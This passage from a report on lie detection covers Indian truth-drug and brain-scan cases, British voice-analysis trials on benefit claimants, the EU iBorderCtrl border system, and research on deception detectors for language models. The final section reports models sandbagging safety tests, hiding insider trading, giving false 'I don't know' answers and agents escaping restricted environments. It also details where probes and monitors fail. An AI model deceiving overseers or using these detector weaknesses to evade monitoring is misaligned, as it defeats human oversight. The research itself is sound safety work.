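The judges wrote that police might obtain consent from suspects in custody with threats or false promises of release, and that poor suspects who did not know their rights might confess merely because they feared the test. Courts therefore have to examine all the circumstances and not rely on a signature alone. Carnegie Council's *Brain Scan Lie Detection* (2010) raised the possibility that suspects also accept scans to avoid harsh police questioning. A magistrate can ask about threats, but a frightened suspect who is going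 back to the same police station may not mention them.

Abdul Wahid Shaikh's account shows that "consent" to these tests can mean little. Police arrested him over the 2006 Mumbai train bombings, which killed more than 200 people, and he underwent several rounds of all three tests. Courts had approved some rounds, but Shaikh says police also forced tests on him in custody. A court acquitted him in 2015, nine years after his arrest.

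### Practice since 2010

Moens found that Indian police have used BEOS in at least 700 investigations since the early 2000s. After *Selvi*, several courts reversed decisions that had relied on tests without proper consent, and some people serving life sentences were later found innocent. But police laboratories continued to buy the system, including one in Raipur that paid the equivalent of about $118,000 in 2024.

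The National Forensic Sciences University, a government institution, trains examiners and promotes the technology abroad. One of its doctoral students, Pravesh Charan, called BEOS "99.99% accurate." Charan said Guyana was buying the system after he had trained police there, and other staff have presented it to officials from Rwanda and Tanzania. The university's teachers blame mistakes on badly prepared examiners rather than on the system. If examiners are always to blame, no error can count as evidence against the test. Foreign police forces that buy the equipment do not have to follow the *Selvi* safeguards.

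In India the results still influence bail decisions, where judges apply the rules of evidence less strictly. Surjaram, a man accused of raping a schoolgirl at knifepoint, asked for all three tests, and a judge released him largely because the results suggested he was innocent. In 2021 another court refused bail to a man accused of raping and murdering a girl after BEOS suggested he was guilty. He had taken the test seven years after the crime, and Wagner doubted that any evidence supports the method after such a long delay.

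In 2018 Justice Jamshed Pardiwala of the Gujarat High Court granted bail to a headmaster accused of raping a seven-year-old pupil. He wrote that he could reach a conclusion "only with the aid of the results of the three scientific tests." The Supreme Court overturned the decision on procedural grounds. In *Sangitaben Shaileshbhai Datana v. State of Gujarat*, apparently the same case, it criticised the High Court for ordering the tests and turning a bail hearing into a "mini trial."

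The Supreme Court has also been inconsistent. In 2023 it sent a group of murder suspects to trial after a lower court had discharged them, partly because that court had "failed to consider" test results that pointed to their guilt. Pardiwala now sits on the Supreme Court and is due to become chief justice in 2028.

### Amlesh Kumar v. State of Bihar

In August 2022 Amlesh Kumar's wife disappeared. He said she had got off a bus on the way to Ayodhya and never returned. Her sister accused him and his family of beating her and demanding dowry, and other suspects told the police that they had thrown her into a river. When Kumar applied for bail, a police officer told the Patna High Court that she would give truth-drug tests to all the accused, and to witnesses if necessary. The court accepted the plan.

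The Supreme Court set that order aside on 9 June 2025 in *Amlesh Kumar v. The State of Bihar* (2025). Justice Sanjay Karol wrote that modern investigative methods must not violate constitutional rights, and that courts should not approve involuntary tests at bail hearings. Pachauri (2025), in *Narco-Analysis and Procedural Abuse in Bail Proceedings in India*, questioned how a High Court could have approved such tests contrary to settled Supreme Court rulings.

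Karol also held that a voluntary truth-drug test, or information found through it, cannot be the sole basis for a conviction. An accused person may ask to take a test when presenting a defence at trial, but has no absolute right to one. The judge must consider whether the consent is free and the safeguards are adequate. Karol thus rejected a Rajasthan High Court ruling that the right to present a defence includes the right to a test.

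Karol repeated from *Selvi* that the result of a voluntary test is not evidence at all, so it is unclear why he needed to rule that it cannot be the only evidence. It is also unclear what a defendant gains by taking a test at the stage for presenting evidence, unless it leads to other evidence that the court can admit. Kumar's case concerned tests that the police wanted, so the Supreme Court did not decide whether a judge may grant bail because of a test that the accused requested, as one did for Surjaram.

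## Automated lie screening of the public in Britain and the European Union

In 2007 the British government began trying out lie-detection software on people claiming benefits, and from 2016 the European Union funded a system to question travellers at its borders. Indian police had tested people they already suspected, but these schemes were meant to score large numbers of mostly honest people so that officials could decide whom to check. Britain dropped its scheme in 2010, and the EU's never went beyond research. EU law now permits such tools on certain conditions, most of which have not yet taken effect.

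### Scoring benefit claimants' phone calls

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the British benefits system, estimated that fraud and error cost it £3.1 billion a year in overpayments. It helped fund trials of "voice risk analysis" by local councils, which handle claims for help with rent and council tax. The software, Layered Voice Analysis from the Israeli company Nemesysco, had done badly in the Oklahoma jail study. Nemesysco says the software detects emotions and thought processes, including the stress of lying, in features of speech that people cannot consciously control. The company distinguishes it from older voice stress analysers such as the one detectives used on Michael Crowe.

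*Voice Risk Analysis Pilots* (Adams, Oldfield and colleagues, 2010) describes how a call worked. After the claimant had filled in the usual paper form, an operator phoned and asked for uncontroversial facts, such as name and address, so that the software could measure the claimant's normal voice. The operator then read out a fixed script about income, savings and household. If the software detected a risk that an answer was untrue, a message flashed on the operator's screen and a beep sounded in the earpiece. The operator did not challenge the answer. At the end, the operator put the claimant on hold and chose a rating based on the alerts, signs such as nervous laughter, and their own experience of handling claims.

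Councils processed low-risk claims quickly. They asked high-risk claimants for more documents, phoned them again or visited them at home, and passed some cases to fraud investigators. They tried to leave out people for whom the screening call seemed unsuitable, including very elderly people and those with learning disabilities or poor English.

Claimants could refuse the call and use the ordinary process, but staff thought that few paid attention to the message about the technology at the start of the call. Most of the claimants whom Adams and colleagues interviewed had not realised that the council had used it on them, so the right to refuse was of little use to them.

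### What the trials found

The trials began in the London borough of Harrow in May 2007. Six more councils joined that year and 18 more from late 2008. They covered 45,000 calls and cost £2.16 million, according to The Irish Times' *UK drops lie detector plans for welfare cheats*. The department's evaluation sorted the results by type of call, and a critical blog post, Ministry of Truth's *Capita still peddling pseudoscience to local authorities*, reproduces them:

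| Type of call | Councils | Strong positive result | Weak positive result | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews of existing claims | 12 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Changes of circumstances | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| New claims | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The blog's author also obtained the underlying data under freedom of information law. Across all the trials, about 51 percent of the high-risk claims that councils checked were wrong, compared with about 22 percent of the low-risk claims they checked. About half of the people investigated as high-risk had therefore made correct claims. Still, a high-risk claim was more than twice as likely to be wrong as a low-risk one, which suggests that the process worked to some extent.

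That evidence is weaker than it seems. By the end of the second phase, councils had fully investigated 1,634 high-risk claims but had not followed up another 1,390, many of them because staff thought the claimant was obviously genuine. If all the claims not followed up were correct and about half of the investigated ones were wrong, only about 28 percent of high-risk claims would have been wrong, not far above the rate for low-risk ones. An overpayment also does not show that anyone lied, since claimants and councils make honest mistakes.

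The figures also don't show what the software contributed, because operators used their own judgement as well when rating claims. Staff told Adams and colleagues that the phone conversation and the script did most to bring out important information. They considered the beeps unreliable, because background noise could set them off and some seemed to come at random. The department could have measured the software's effect by having some operators use the same script with the software switched off.

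Some councils made large claims for the technology. Newspapers reported that Lambeth had caught nearly 400 fraudsters, but the department's data showed 192 overpaid claimants, of whom the process had rated only 29 high risk. Harrow's reported savings fell from £420,000 to £110,000 within a year. The higher figure was based on the assumption that 132 people who had refused to complete the call would otherwise have cheated.

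The jobcentre trial went no better. Azara Blog's *Government drops phone-based lie detection system in job centres* (2009) quotes a BBC report that almost two thirds of the people first rated high risk at a Nottinghamshire jobcentre were genuine. Nobody knows how people rated high risk felt about the process. Adams and colleagues wanted to interview them but received too few names, and all 43 claimants they interviewed had been rated low risk.

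### Why the department dropped it

In 2010 the Department for Work and Pensions decided not to adopt the software because it "could not conclude that VRA worked effectively and consistently in a benefits environment" (*Freedom of Information request 3039/2011*, 2011). A spokeswoman had also called it poor value for money. These reasons were practical, and the department had not examined the science behind the software. The department noted in its evaluation that the process might work elsewhere.

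In 2007 the Swedish phonetics researchers Anders Eriksson and Francisco Lacerda analysed Nemesysco's patent and concluded that the company's software was "at the astrology end of the validity spectrum." The journal's publisher withdrew their article from its website after Nemesysco's founder complained.

The department had judged only its own trials, so the outsourcing company Capita, which held the British public-sector rights to the software, could keep selling it to councils. Southwark, in south London, later used it to check people who claimed a council tax discount for living alone. The council said it had caught nearly 4,000 fraudsters and saved more than £1.4 million in four months. Some of that saving may be real, because people who believe the software works may withdraw false claims. But a council that relies on this effect has little reason to find out how many honest people the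 software flags.

### iBorderCtrl, from video to risk score

The EU's project, iBorderCtrl, ran for three years from September 2016 and received €4.5 million in EU funding, according to *EU*, a statement by the free-expression group ARTICLE 19. It was meant for non-EU citizens arriving at land borders. Before travelling, they would register online and answer questions from a computer-generated border guard in uniform while a webcam recorded their faces.

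The lie detector was based on Silent Talker, a program from Manchester Metropolitan University. It uses neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples. O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues (2018), in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing*, explain how it turns a video into a score:

1. In each frame of video, some networks find objects such as the head and the eyes, and others decide what state they are in, for example whether the left eye is closed or half closed.
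2. The program follows 38 features of this kind, called channels, and summarises each second of video as a set of 38 numbers.
3. A final network gives each second a score between −1 for truthful and +1 for deceptive.
4. The program averages the scores over the whole answer. An average of +0.05 or more counts as deceptive, −0.05 or less as truthful, and anything in between as unknown.

Critics often describe the system as reading micro-expressions, which are brief, involuntary displays of emotion, as Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2020) do in *The politics of deceptive borders*. O'Shea and colleagues say that it uses much smaller movements, and that research on micro-expressions does not justify their use at borders. They also dismiss voice stress analysis as no better than chance, citing Eriksson and Lacerda's withdrawn article.

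The system's network learns which combinations of movements go with lies, and no single movement indicates lying. Its developers argue that it therefore does not depend on any psychologist's theory being correct. But the network can be no better than its examples. If liars in an experiment move their faces differently from smugglers at a real border, there is no theory to suggest which patterns would still indicate lying.

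### The test on 32 people

O'Shea and colleagues trained and tested the system on 32 volunteers, each of whom packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions such as "What is in your case?" Fifteen of them packed harmless items and answered as themselves. The other 17 had a false identity and carried fake contraband, such as soap powder in place of drugs. The border guard was a still picture with a synthetic voice, and a hidden person decided when to move on to the next question.

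In the first test, the network classified about 97 percent of the one-second samples correctly. But it had trained on other seconds of video from the same volunteers, each of whom either told the truth or lied throughout, so it could have scored well by recognising faces.

The second test was fairer because it used people the network had not seen. In each of nine rounds, the researchers trained the network on 30 people and tested it on the other two, one truthful and one lying. Average accuracy was 75.6 percent for truthful people and 73.7 percent for liars, which is the source of the 75 percent figure in news reports. Accuracy varied widely between individuals, from 100 percent for five of the nine liars to 10 percent for another, and it was 50 percent or less for three of the nine truthful people. With so few people and so much variation, the true average for liars could plausibly be below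 50 percent.

Even the fairer test's result is probably too high, because the researchers had adjusted the cut-offs by hand using data from the same experiment. The group was also unbalanced. Only ten of the 32 participants were women, three of them in the truthful group, and only ten were Asian or Arabic. The developers acknowledged the imbalance and wanted more data. Crockett told New Scientist in 2018 that the team expected to reach 85 percent accuracy.

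### Whether a human officer solves the problem

Developers and officials answered concerns about errors by stressing that the score would only guide border guards, who would decide whom to admit. SecurityBrief UK reported that the system would combine the score with checks on documents, fingerprints, palm veins and the face to recalculate the traveller's risk before a guard took over.

The base-rate formula shows how much work this would leave for the guards. Suppose 10,000 travellers use a crossing in a day and 10 of them are lying about something serious. The first column below uses the average accuracy in the test as the accuracy per traveller. The other columns show the results if the team had reached its target of 85 percent.

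| | Accuracy in the test, 10 liars | 85 percent accuracy, 10 liars | 85 percent accuracy, 100 liars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liars flagged, on average | 7.4 | 8.5 | 85 |
| Truthful travellers flagged | 2,443 | 1,499 | 1,485 |
| Chance that a flagged traveller is lying | About 1 in 330 | About 1 in 180 | About 1 in 18 |

If guards in this example could check only 2,450 travellers, they would find about seven of the ten liars by using the score and two or three by choosing at random. This is the strongest point in the developers' favour, but border guards don't choose at random now, and nobody compared the system with their usual methods.

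Checking the flagged travellers at ten minutes each would take about 50 guards a full eight-hour shift every day, or about 30 guards if the system reached its target accuracy. The guards would also need a better method than relying on their own impressions, which are little more accurate than guesses. Searching a suitcase can reveal drugs, but it is much harder to check whether someone intends to leave when a visa expires.

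Guards who found one liar among several hundred flagged travellers would probably soon start ignoring the score. Staff in the British trials often overruled the software in this way, leaving high-risk claims unchecked. They protected honest claimants only by ignoring the result. Guards who trusted the score might treat nervous, honest travellers as liars. Minkin and Brandner argue in *Borderline decisions?* that using the system to support border guards' decisions lacks justification.

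More than 700 million people enter the EU each year, according to the European Commission. If the system screened one in ten of them at 85 percent accuracy, it would wrongly flag about 10 million a year.

### Breyer v. European Research Executive Agency

Outsiders had trouble checking any of this. The Intercept (2019) reported that researchers who asked for the project's documents received hundreds of pages, many completely blacked out. Patrick Breyer, a German digital rights activist who later sat in the European Parliament, made his own request in November 2018. He sued after the EU's research agency refused most of it to protect the commercial interests of the companies and universities involved.

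Breyer won in part, according to the Italian text of the EU General Court's judgment, *Sentenza del Tribunale (Decima Sezione)* (2021). The agency had failed to answer his request for the documents on the project's approval. It had also withheld whole documents when only some passages were commercially sensitive.

| Documents | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Approval of the project | The agency had to decide on the request |
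| Document on the ethics adviser | Full access |
| Ethics reports, legal review, technical requirements and system design | Access to the parts that were not commercially sensitive |
| Data-collection devices and publicity plans | More access than before |
| Quality plan, progress reports and annual reports | Stayed secret |

The public could read general discussion of whether such technology is reliable, ethical and legal, but not the assessment of iBorderCtrl's own technology, as Breyer complained in *Breyer appeals court ruling on secretive EU AI „video lie detector“ research*. The General Court accepted that the public had an interest in debating whether to fund such surveillance technology, but held that the published results would be enough for that debate because the project was only research.

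That argument has some merit, because the developers' published paper showed how small and uneven the test was. But the developers choose what to publish, and a debate that starts after the research has ended is too late to affect the funding.

Breyer appealed, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed the appeal on 7 September 2023. De Bandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's summary, reports that the judges nevertheless found two legal errors in the earlier ruling. The General Court had treated the right of EU institutions and governments to see project results as a substitute for public access, although what they see stays confidential. It had also relied on the participants' duty to respect fundamental rights, but the Court of Justice said the duty did not prove that they had obeyed it, so it could not justify refusing documents that would let people check. Neither error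 changed the outcome, because the General Court had given these reasons only in addition to others.

In *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*, Breyer concluded from the ruling that only the tools and technologies developed in a project can be trade secrets, that results are not automatically secret, and that the public can request documents while research is still under way. He also said the released papers, which remain partly blacked out, proved that everyone involved knew that using the system would be illegal and unethical.

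### The EU Artificial Intelligence Act

In 2024 the EU adopted the Artificial Intelligence Act, which sets rules for AI according to the risk of each use. Its list of high-risk uses includes "polygraphs or similar tools" for police and for migration, asylum and border authorities. The Act covers only AI systems, so a polygraph whose charts an examiner scores by hand falls outside it. It also does not apply to British authorities.

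| Use | Rule | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions from people's faces, voices or bodies at work or in education | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | In force since February 2025 |
| Recognising emotions or intentions elsewhere | High-risk; users must tell the people concerned | The duty to tell people has applied since August 2026, with an exception for lawful crime detection; the high-risk duties are postponed |
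| AI lie detectors for police, migration and border authorities | High-risk | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Public authorities' assessment of eligibility for benefits | High-risk | Postponed to December 2027 |

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027. Makers must then test their systems, use suitable and representative data, keep records, state how accurate each system is, and design it so that people can oversee it. Public bodies must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. The deadline is August 2030 for high-risk systems that public authorities already use when the duties take effect.

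Classing a tool as high-risk does not authorise its use, so a border force would still need a basis in EU or national law. But the Act does not ban lie detectors at borders, and it sets no minimum accuracy. A system that was right 75 percent of the time could in principle meet the requirement if its maker reported that figure and showed that it was appropriate for the purpose. The Act requires makers to help users guard against over-relying on the output, but oversight does not change the share of flagged travellers who are honest.

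The ban at work is stricter, and the European Commission's guidelines extend it to recruitment, so it would probably cover the software that scored Brendan Baker's face and voice in his CVS interview. It is less clear whether it covers a pure lie detector. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring "emotions or intentions", but the ban refers only to emotions, so an employer could argue that deceit is not an emotion. That argument would be weak for any tool that works by detecting stress or fear.

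Laboratory research is exempt from these duties, so they would not apply to a repeat of the 32-person experiment. Trials in real conditions are not exempt in the same way. Makers of high-risk systems and public bodies that use them must also register the systems in an EU database, but entries for police, migration and border systems go into a section closed to the public.

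## Lie detectors for AI models

iBorderCtrl used a neural network to score travellers for signs of lying. Researchers also build detectors that check neural networks for lying, mainly the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents. The best-known kind, the deception probe, reads a model's internal activity, which provides far more information than a polygraph records. Probes are close to perfect at detecting lies like those they were trained on, but most have done much worse on other lies. Researchers also often can't be sure that the model was lying.

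### Why developers want to know

A model might behave well during safety tests and differently after release, or it might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which is known as sandbagging. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) calls such behavior "strategic deception", meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Developers could run a lie detector during safety tests, after release, or as part of training.

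Lie detectors for AI have recently become more of a practical need. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents in which AI agents escaped their restricted environments, hacked companies and governments, and tried to mislead people. A developer can have a second model read everything an agent writes, including its chain of thought, the working notes that many models write before they answer. But this is expensive, and it depends on the notes reflecting what the agent is really doing. A probe costs much less to run and doesn't need the notes.

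How accurate a detector must be depends on its use. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) describes two hopes for detectors. The weak hope is that they give auditors useful hints alongside other tools. The strong hope is that they support confident claims about what a model believes, for example that there is at least a 95 percent chance it does not believe it has a certain goal. Polygraph examiners have long faced a similar gap between giving investigators a lead and providing proof in court.

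### How a deception probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A deception probe is a small classifier that reads these lists. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common way to make one:

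1. Collect about 200 short factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
2. Feed each statement to the model as its own answer twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations at one layer, leaving out the last five tokens so that the probe can't go by whether the finished statement is true.
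4. Fit a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is high after the deceptive instruction and low after the honest one.

The score is w·h + b, where h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives the usual formula for turning this score into a probability of deception, σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Suppose there were only three activations, with h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.5. The score would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.6, and the probability about 65 percent. This 65 percent is not the chance that a real answer is a lie, because half of the training examples were deceptive and very few real answers are.

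An even simpler probe sets w to the difference between the average activations for deceptive and honest examples. Either way, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far a token's activations lie along it. Researchers usually score a whole answer by averaging over its tokens. They then set a threshold, often one that only 1 percent of answers to ordinary requests exceed.

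The weights capture whatever differs between the two instructions, which could be an intention to deceive or something that accompanies it. Researchers had the same problem when they subtracted one brain scan from another.

### Detectors that only question the model

Other detectors use only a model's text or stated answers, not its internal activity. In 2023 Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues asked a model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie, and trained a classifier on the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no". Cooney and colleagues reported that this method had an accuracy index of 0.76 for lies told to reach a goal. Another approach is to give the conversation and the chain of thought to a second model, which judges whether the first one lied.

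The simplest approach is to ask the model whether it lied, but this can produce false confessions. Cooney and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training. It wrongly answered yes to four, including whether it had a hidden objective. In another set of questions, it falsely admitted about 20 percent of the time to behaviours such as inventing citations, while two newer models did so at most 2.5 percent of the time. Self-reports may therefore become more useful as models improve, but a false confession harms an audit as much as a false positive from another detector.

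### Goldowsky-Dill's probe and the base rate

In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on paired instructions and simple facts, then tested it in situations very unlike its training data. In one, a model playing a stock trader hid its insider trading from its boss. In another, a model deliberately underperformed on safety tests. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers with a false positive rate of 1 percent. This was good evidence that a probe trained on simple facts could detect more serious deception, although it sometimes flagged completely honest answers.

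Some of the probe's published accuracy came from how its threshold was set. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could reproduce the published results only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which had set the threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of the average scores of whole answers. When they corrected it, the detection rate on a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96 percent to 73.2 percent.

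Even at the higher detection rate, most of the probe's alarms would be false if deception were rare. If one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, then among a million answers the probe would flag 96 of the 100 deceptive ones and 9,999 honest ones, so only about 1 in 105 alarms would be correct. At the corrected detection rate, about 1 in 138 alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the probe could flag only about one honest answer in 10,000.

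The probe can still be useful as a first filter. It would cut a million answers to about 10,100 while keeping nearly all of the deceptive ones, and a slower, more accurate detector could then check those that remain. Spy screening lacked such a second test. Several candidates exist for AI models, but a second detector helps only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

The accuracy index can hide poor performance at the very strict threshold a developer needs, because it averages over every possible threshold. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on AI agents that falsified things under pressure. The probe's index was 0.979, but it caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs when it flagged 2 percent of neutral turns, and only 18.9 percent when it flagged 1 percent.

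### Liars' Bench and the many kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, which Kieron Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, made it possible to test detectors on many kinds of lie at once. It contains 72,863 lies and honest answers in seven sets, all produced by the four models it covers. Its creators count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false, and they take the model's belief to be what it consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes how one set applies this definition. The model is told to be truthful or to deceive, and a user asks whether a statement is true. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and judges the statement correctly without that instruction.

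*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes trained on paired instructions did little better than chance on most of the seven test sets when the threshold was set to flag 1 percent of ordinary answers. In the hardest set, models claimed not to know the answer to a hazardous question that they had answered before. On Llama 3.3 70B, the benchmark's probe had an accuracy index of 0.12 on this set, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A judge model that read the text was the best detector overall, but it also failed on this set because a false "I don't know" looks just like a true one.

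Bad labels may explain some of these failures. Cooney and colleagues rechecked a related set of answers to hazardous questions, all marked wrong, using a model that doesn't refuse such questions. It disagreed with the answer key on 34 percent of Llama's supposed lies. The checking model may also have made mistakes, but a detector can't score well if many of the "lies" are correct answers.

Natarajan and colleagues looked for the cause in the way researchers train probes. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 percent of the differences in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5 percent. They then compared probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers:

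| Probe | Average accuracy index over ten sets |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe, chosen on separate data | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each set, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

A probe trained on part of one set and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on the index for nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore contain plenty of information that separates lies from honest answers within a set, but a probe trained on one kind of lie misses much of that information in another kind.

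Natarajan and colleagues recommend that developers decide which kind of deception they fear most and train a probe for it. The 0.797 figure is too optimistic because it comes from picking the best probe after seeing the results. In a fairer test with 16 types of deception named in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of them and ranked among the top three probes for 8. The approach also depends on knowing in advance what a dishonest model would lie about.

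The study's standard probe often flagged harmless fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer by a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, whose instructions encouraged it to play down safety problems. If the probe flagged that answer because the role encouraged deception, it had probably learned to detect something other than lying.

### What a model believes, and when it is only playing a part

Polygraph researchers often could not be sure who had committed a crime, but they could assume that a guilty suspect knew what he had done. Researchers studying a language model may not know whether it has any belief that its answer could contradict. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe three versions of this problem.

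Some deception is only a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator without any idea of what the predator thinks, whereas a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice is probably more like the opossum, so a detector that catches its lies may not catch deliberate deception. To tell the two kinds of deception apart, researchers have to change the situation and see whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes.

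Role-play is harder to classify. In one example from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model is cast as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and the president asks whether there has been a breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, and assured the president that everything was safe. The benchmark would label this dishonest, but an author who writes a lying character isn't lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who most likely wrote prompts like these, it commonly guessed an AI safety researcher.

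A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model. Under ordinary questioning, Gemini kept identifying itself as Qwen. It stopped only when they showed it convincing evidence or used prompts designed to break through its instructions. They think Gemini may have been sincere. If so, a detector that did not flag the answer would be correct, even if a researcher had mislabelled it as a lie.

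One way around the problem is to look only for statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. This is easier to define, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes. Another way is to accept the chain of thought as evidence when a model writes there that it intends to deceive. This works for current models that spell out their plans, but it counts any lie whose intent the model doesn't write down as honest, so it can't show whether a detector would catch such lies.

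### Flat-earthers and medieval physicians

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, settled the question of role-play by definition. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant self, even if it fits the character the model is playing. Their reason is practical, since a user who hears a falsehood is misled whatever the model's internal reason for it. People who think role-play isn't lying can read the experiment as a test of whether probes detect falsehood.

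They gave three models 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from Orwell's *1984*. For each question, they collected the model's correct answer as an ordinary assistant and its false answer in character, 8,916 answers in all. Most earlier probes separated the two groups well. But every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and no true answer did, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. The researchers therefore put both answers after the same character instruction and scored them again. These are some of the accuracy indexes for Llama 3.3 70B:

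| Probe | Each answer after its own instruction | Both answers after the character instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's paired-instruction probe | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Cooney's "did you lie?" probe | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Cundy and Gleave's probe | 0.906 | 0.901 |
| von Klinski's new probe | 0.980 | 0.976 |

Two of the earlier probes fell below chance. To find out what they had been tracking, von Klinski and colleagues built sets in which the true answer broke an instruction and the false one obeyed it. For example, a user asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the options are "(13)" and "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes ranked the wrong answer as more truthful, and the exception gave reversed results on other tests. Models usually learn to be honest and to follow instructions at the same time, so a probe can easily pick up one in place of the other. This would also explain why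 the standard probe flagged the candid Boeing spokesperson.

The new probe's perfect scores on these sets are unsurprising because its training data included questions where the model had to answer wrongly to follow instructions. Its scores on the characters are better evidence because it had not trained on them, and its index stayed at 0.900 or above on all three models. There are probably other confusions of this kind. On one model, Cooney's probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for such confusions, but its index was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character instruction.

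### Models trained to keep a secret

Researchers can also train a secret into a model so that they know when it is lying about it. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists breed for experiments. For example, if they have taught a model that the user is a woman and trained it to deny knowing this, they know its denial is false.

Researchers still have to check that the model holds the belief and hasn't just memorised the denial. Cooney and colleagues examined seven earlier families of models meant to lie about their beliefs and found limited evidence that most held those beliefs. One model that should have believed the user was a woman still assumed a man 23 percent of the time. They trained 13 models of their own, with seven different secrets, and kept only answers in which the belief appeared in the chain of thought. They also tested the belief indirectly.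 For example, when a user asks for "I went to the bakery" in French, the verb's ending depends on the speaker's gender. In new situations like this, the models based on Qwen 3.6 used the secret gender 78 percent of the time, and those based on Qwen 3.5 used it 60 percent of the time. Even a model that holds the belief is unlikely to score perfectly, because it could often answer without using the belief.

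The researchers then compared detectors on two kinds of lie. In the first, 31 models lied because a prompt told or pressured them to. All the detectors did better on more capable models, which is encouraging because developers worry most about those models. The second kind involved the trained secrets. The table gives median balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. Guessing scores 0.5.

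| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained secrets | Accuracy index on trained secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Probe read while the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked many lies above honest answers, with an index of 0.75. But its threshold had been set on ordinary answers and didn't suit these models, so its classifications were hardly better than chance. A judge model that read the chain of thought did best, at 0.82, though the comparison favours it because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the chain of thought. Cooney and colleagues concluded that the strong hope is far out of reach for current methods and the weak hope is plausible.

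Training models to keep secrets only partly solves the ground-truth problem. To prove that a model believes the opposite of what it says, researchers need another way to read its beliefs, which is itself a lie detector. Their test cases therefore leave out any lie that no method can detect. The studies that checked polygraph charts against confessions had a similar gap. A model that learned to lie some other way might also differ internally from one that researchers trained to lie.

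### The same sentence as a lie and as the truth

The clearest test for a probe uses two identical sentences, one true and one false, so that it can't distinguish them by their wording. Al Zami and colleagues found 190 cases in which Llama 3.3 70B had replied "I do not know the answer." In 78 of them, the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and in the other 112 it hadn't.

The researchers tried two kinds of probe. The first came from having the model play deceptive and honest characters. On these identical replies its index was about 0.72, no better than the upper end of the range for random directions (0.733). The second came from 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded private details. They inserted the same denial after every question and took the difference in activations between the two sets. This probe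 reached 0.793. It did better on the open model Mistral, only just beat random directions on Qwen, and failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test.

Al Zami and colleagues also tested their detectors at strict thresholds that let each one flag 1 percent of honest answers. Averaged over the benchmark's sets, none caught more than 47 percent of the lies on any model. Their combined detector would have come 16th out of 30 in an outside competition. A single direction recovers only part of the signal that separates lies from honest answers.

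Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results by using more data and larger probes. They collected 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, half of them containing a falsehood. To avoid guessing what a model believes, they mostly used falsehoods that are evident from the conversation itself, such as an assistant misreporting a result it has just received. Their largest probe reads six layers and many tokens together. Before scoring, they add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compare the scores for the answers "yes" and "no".

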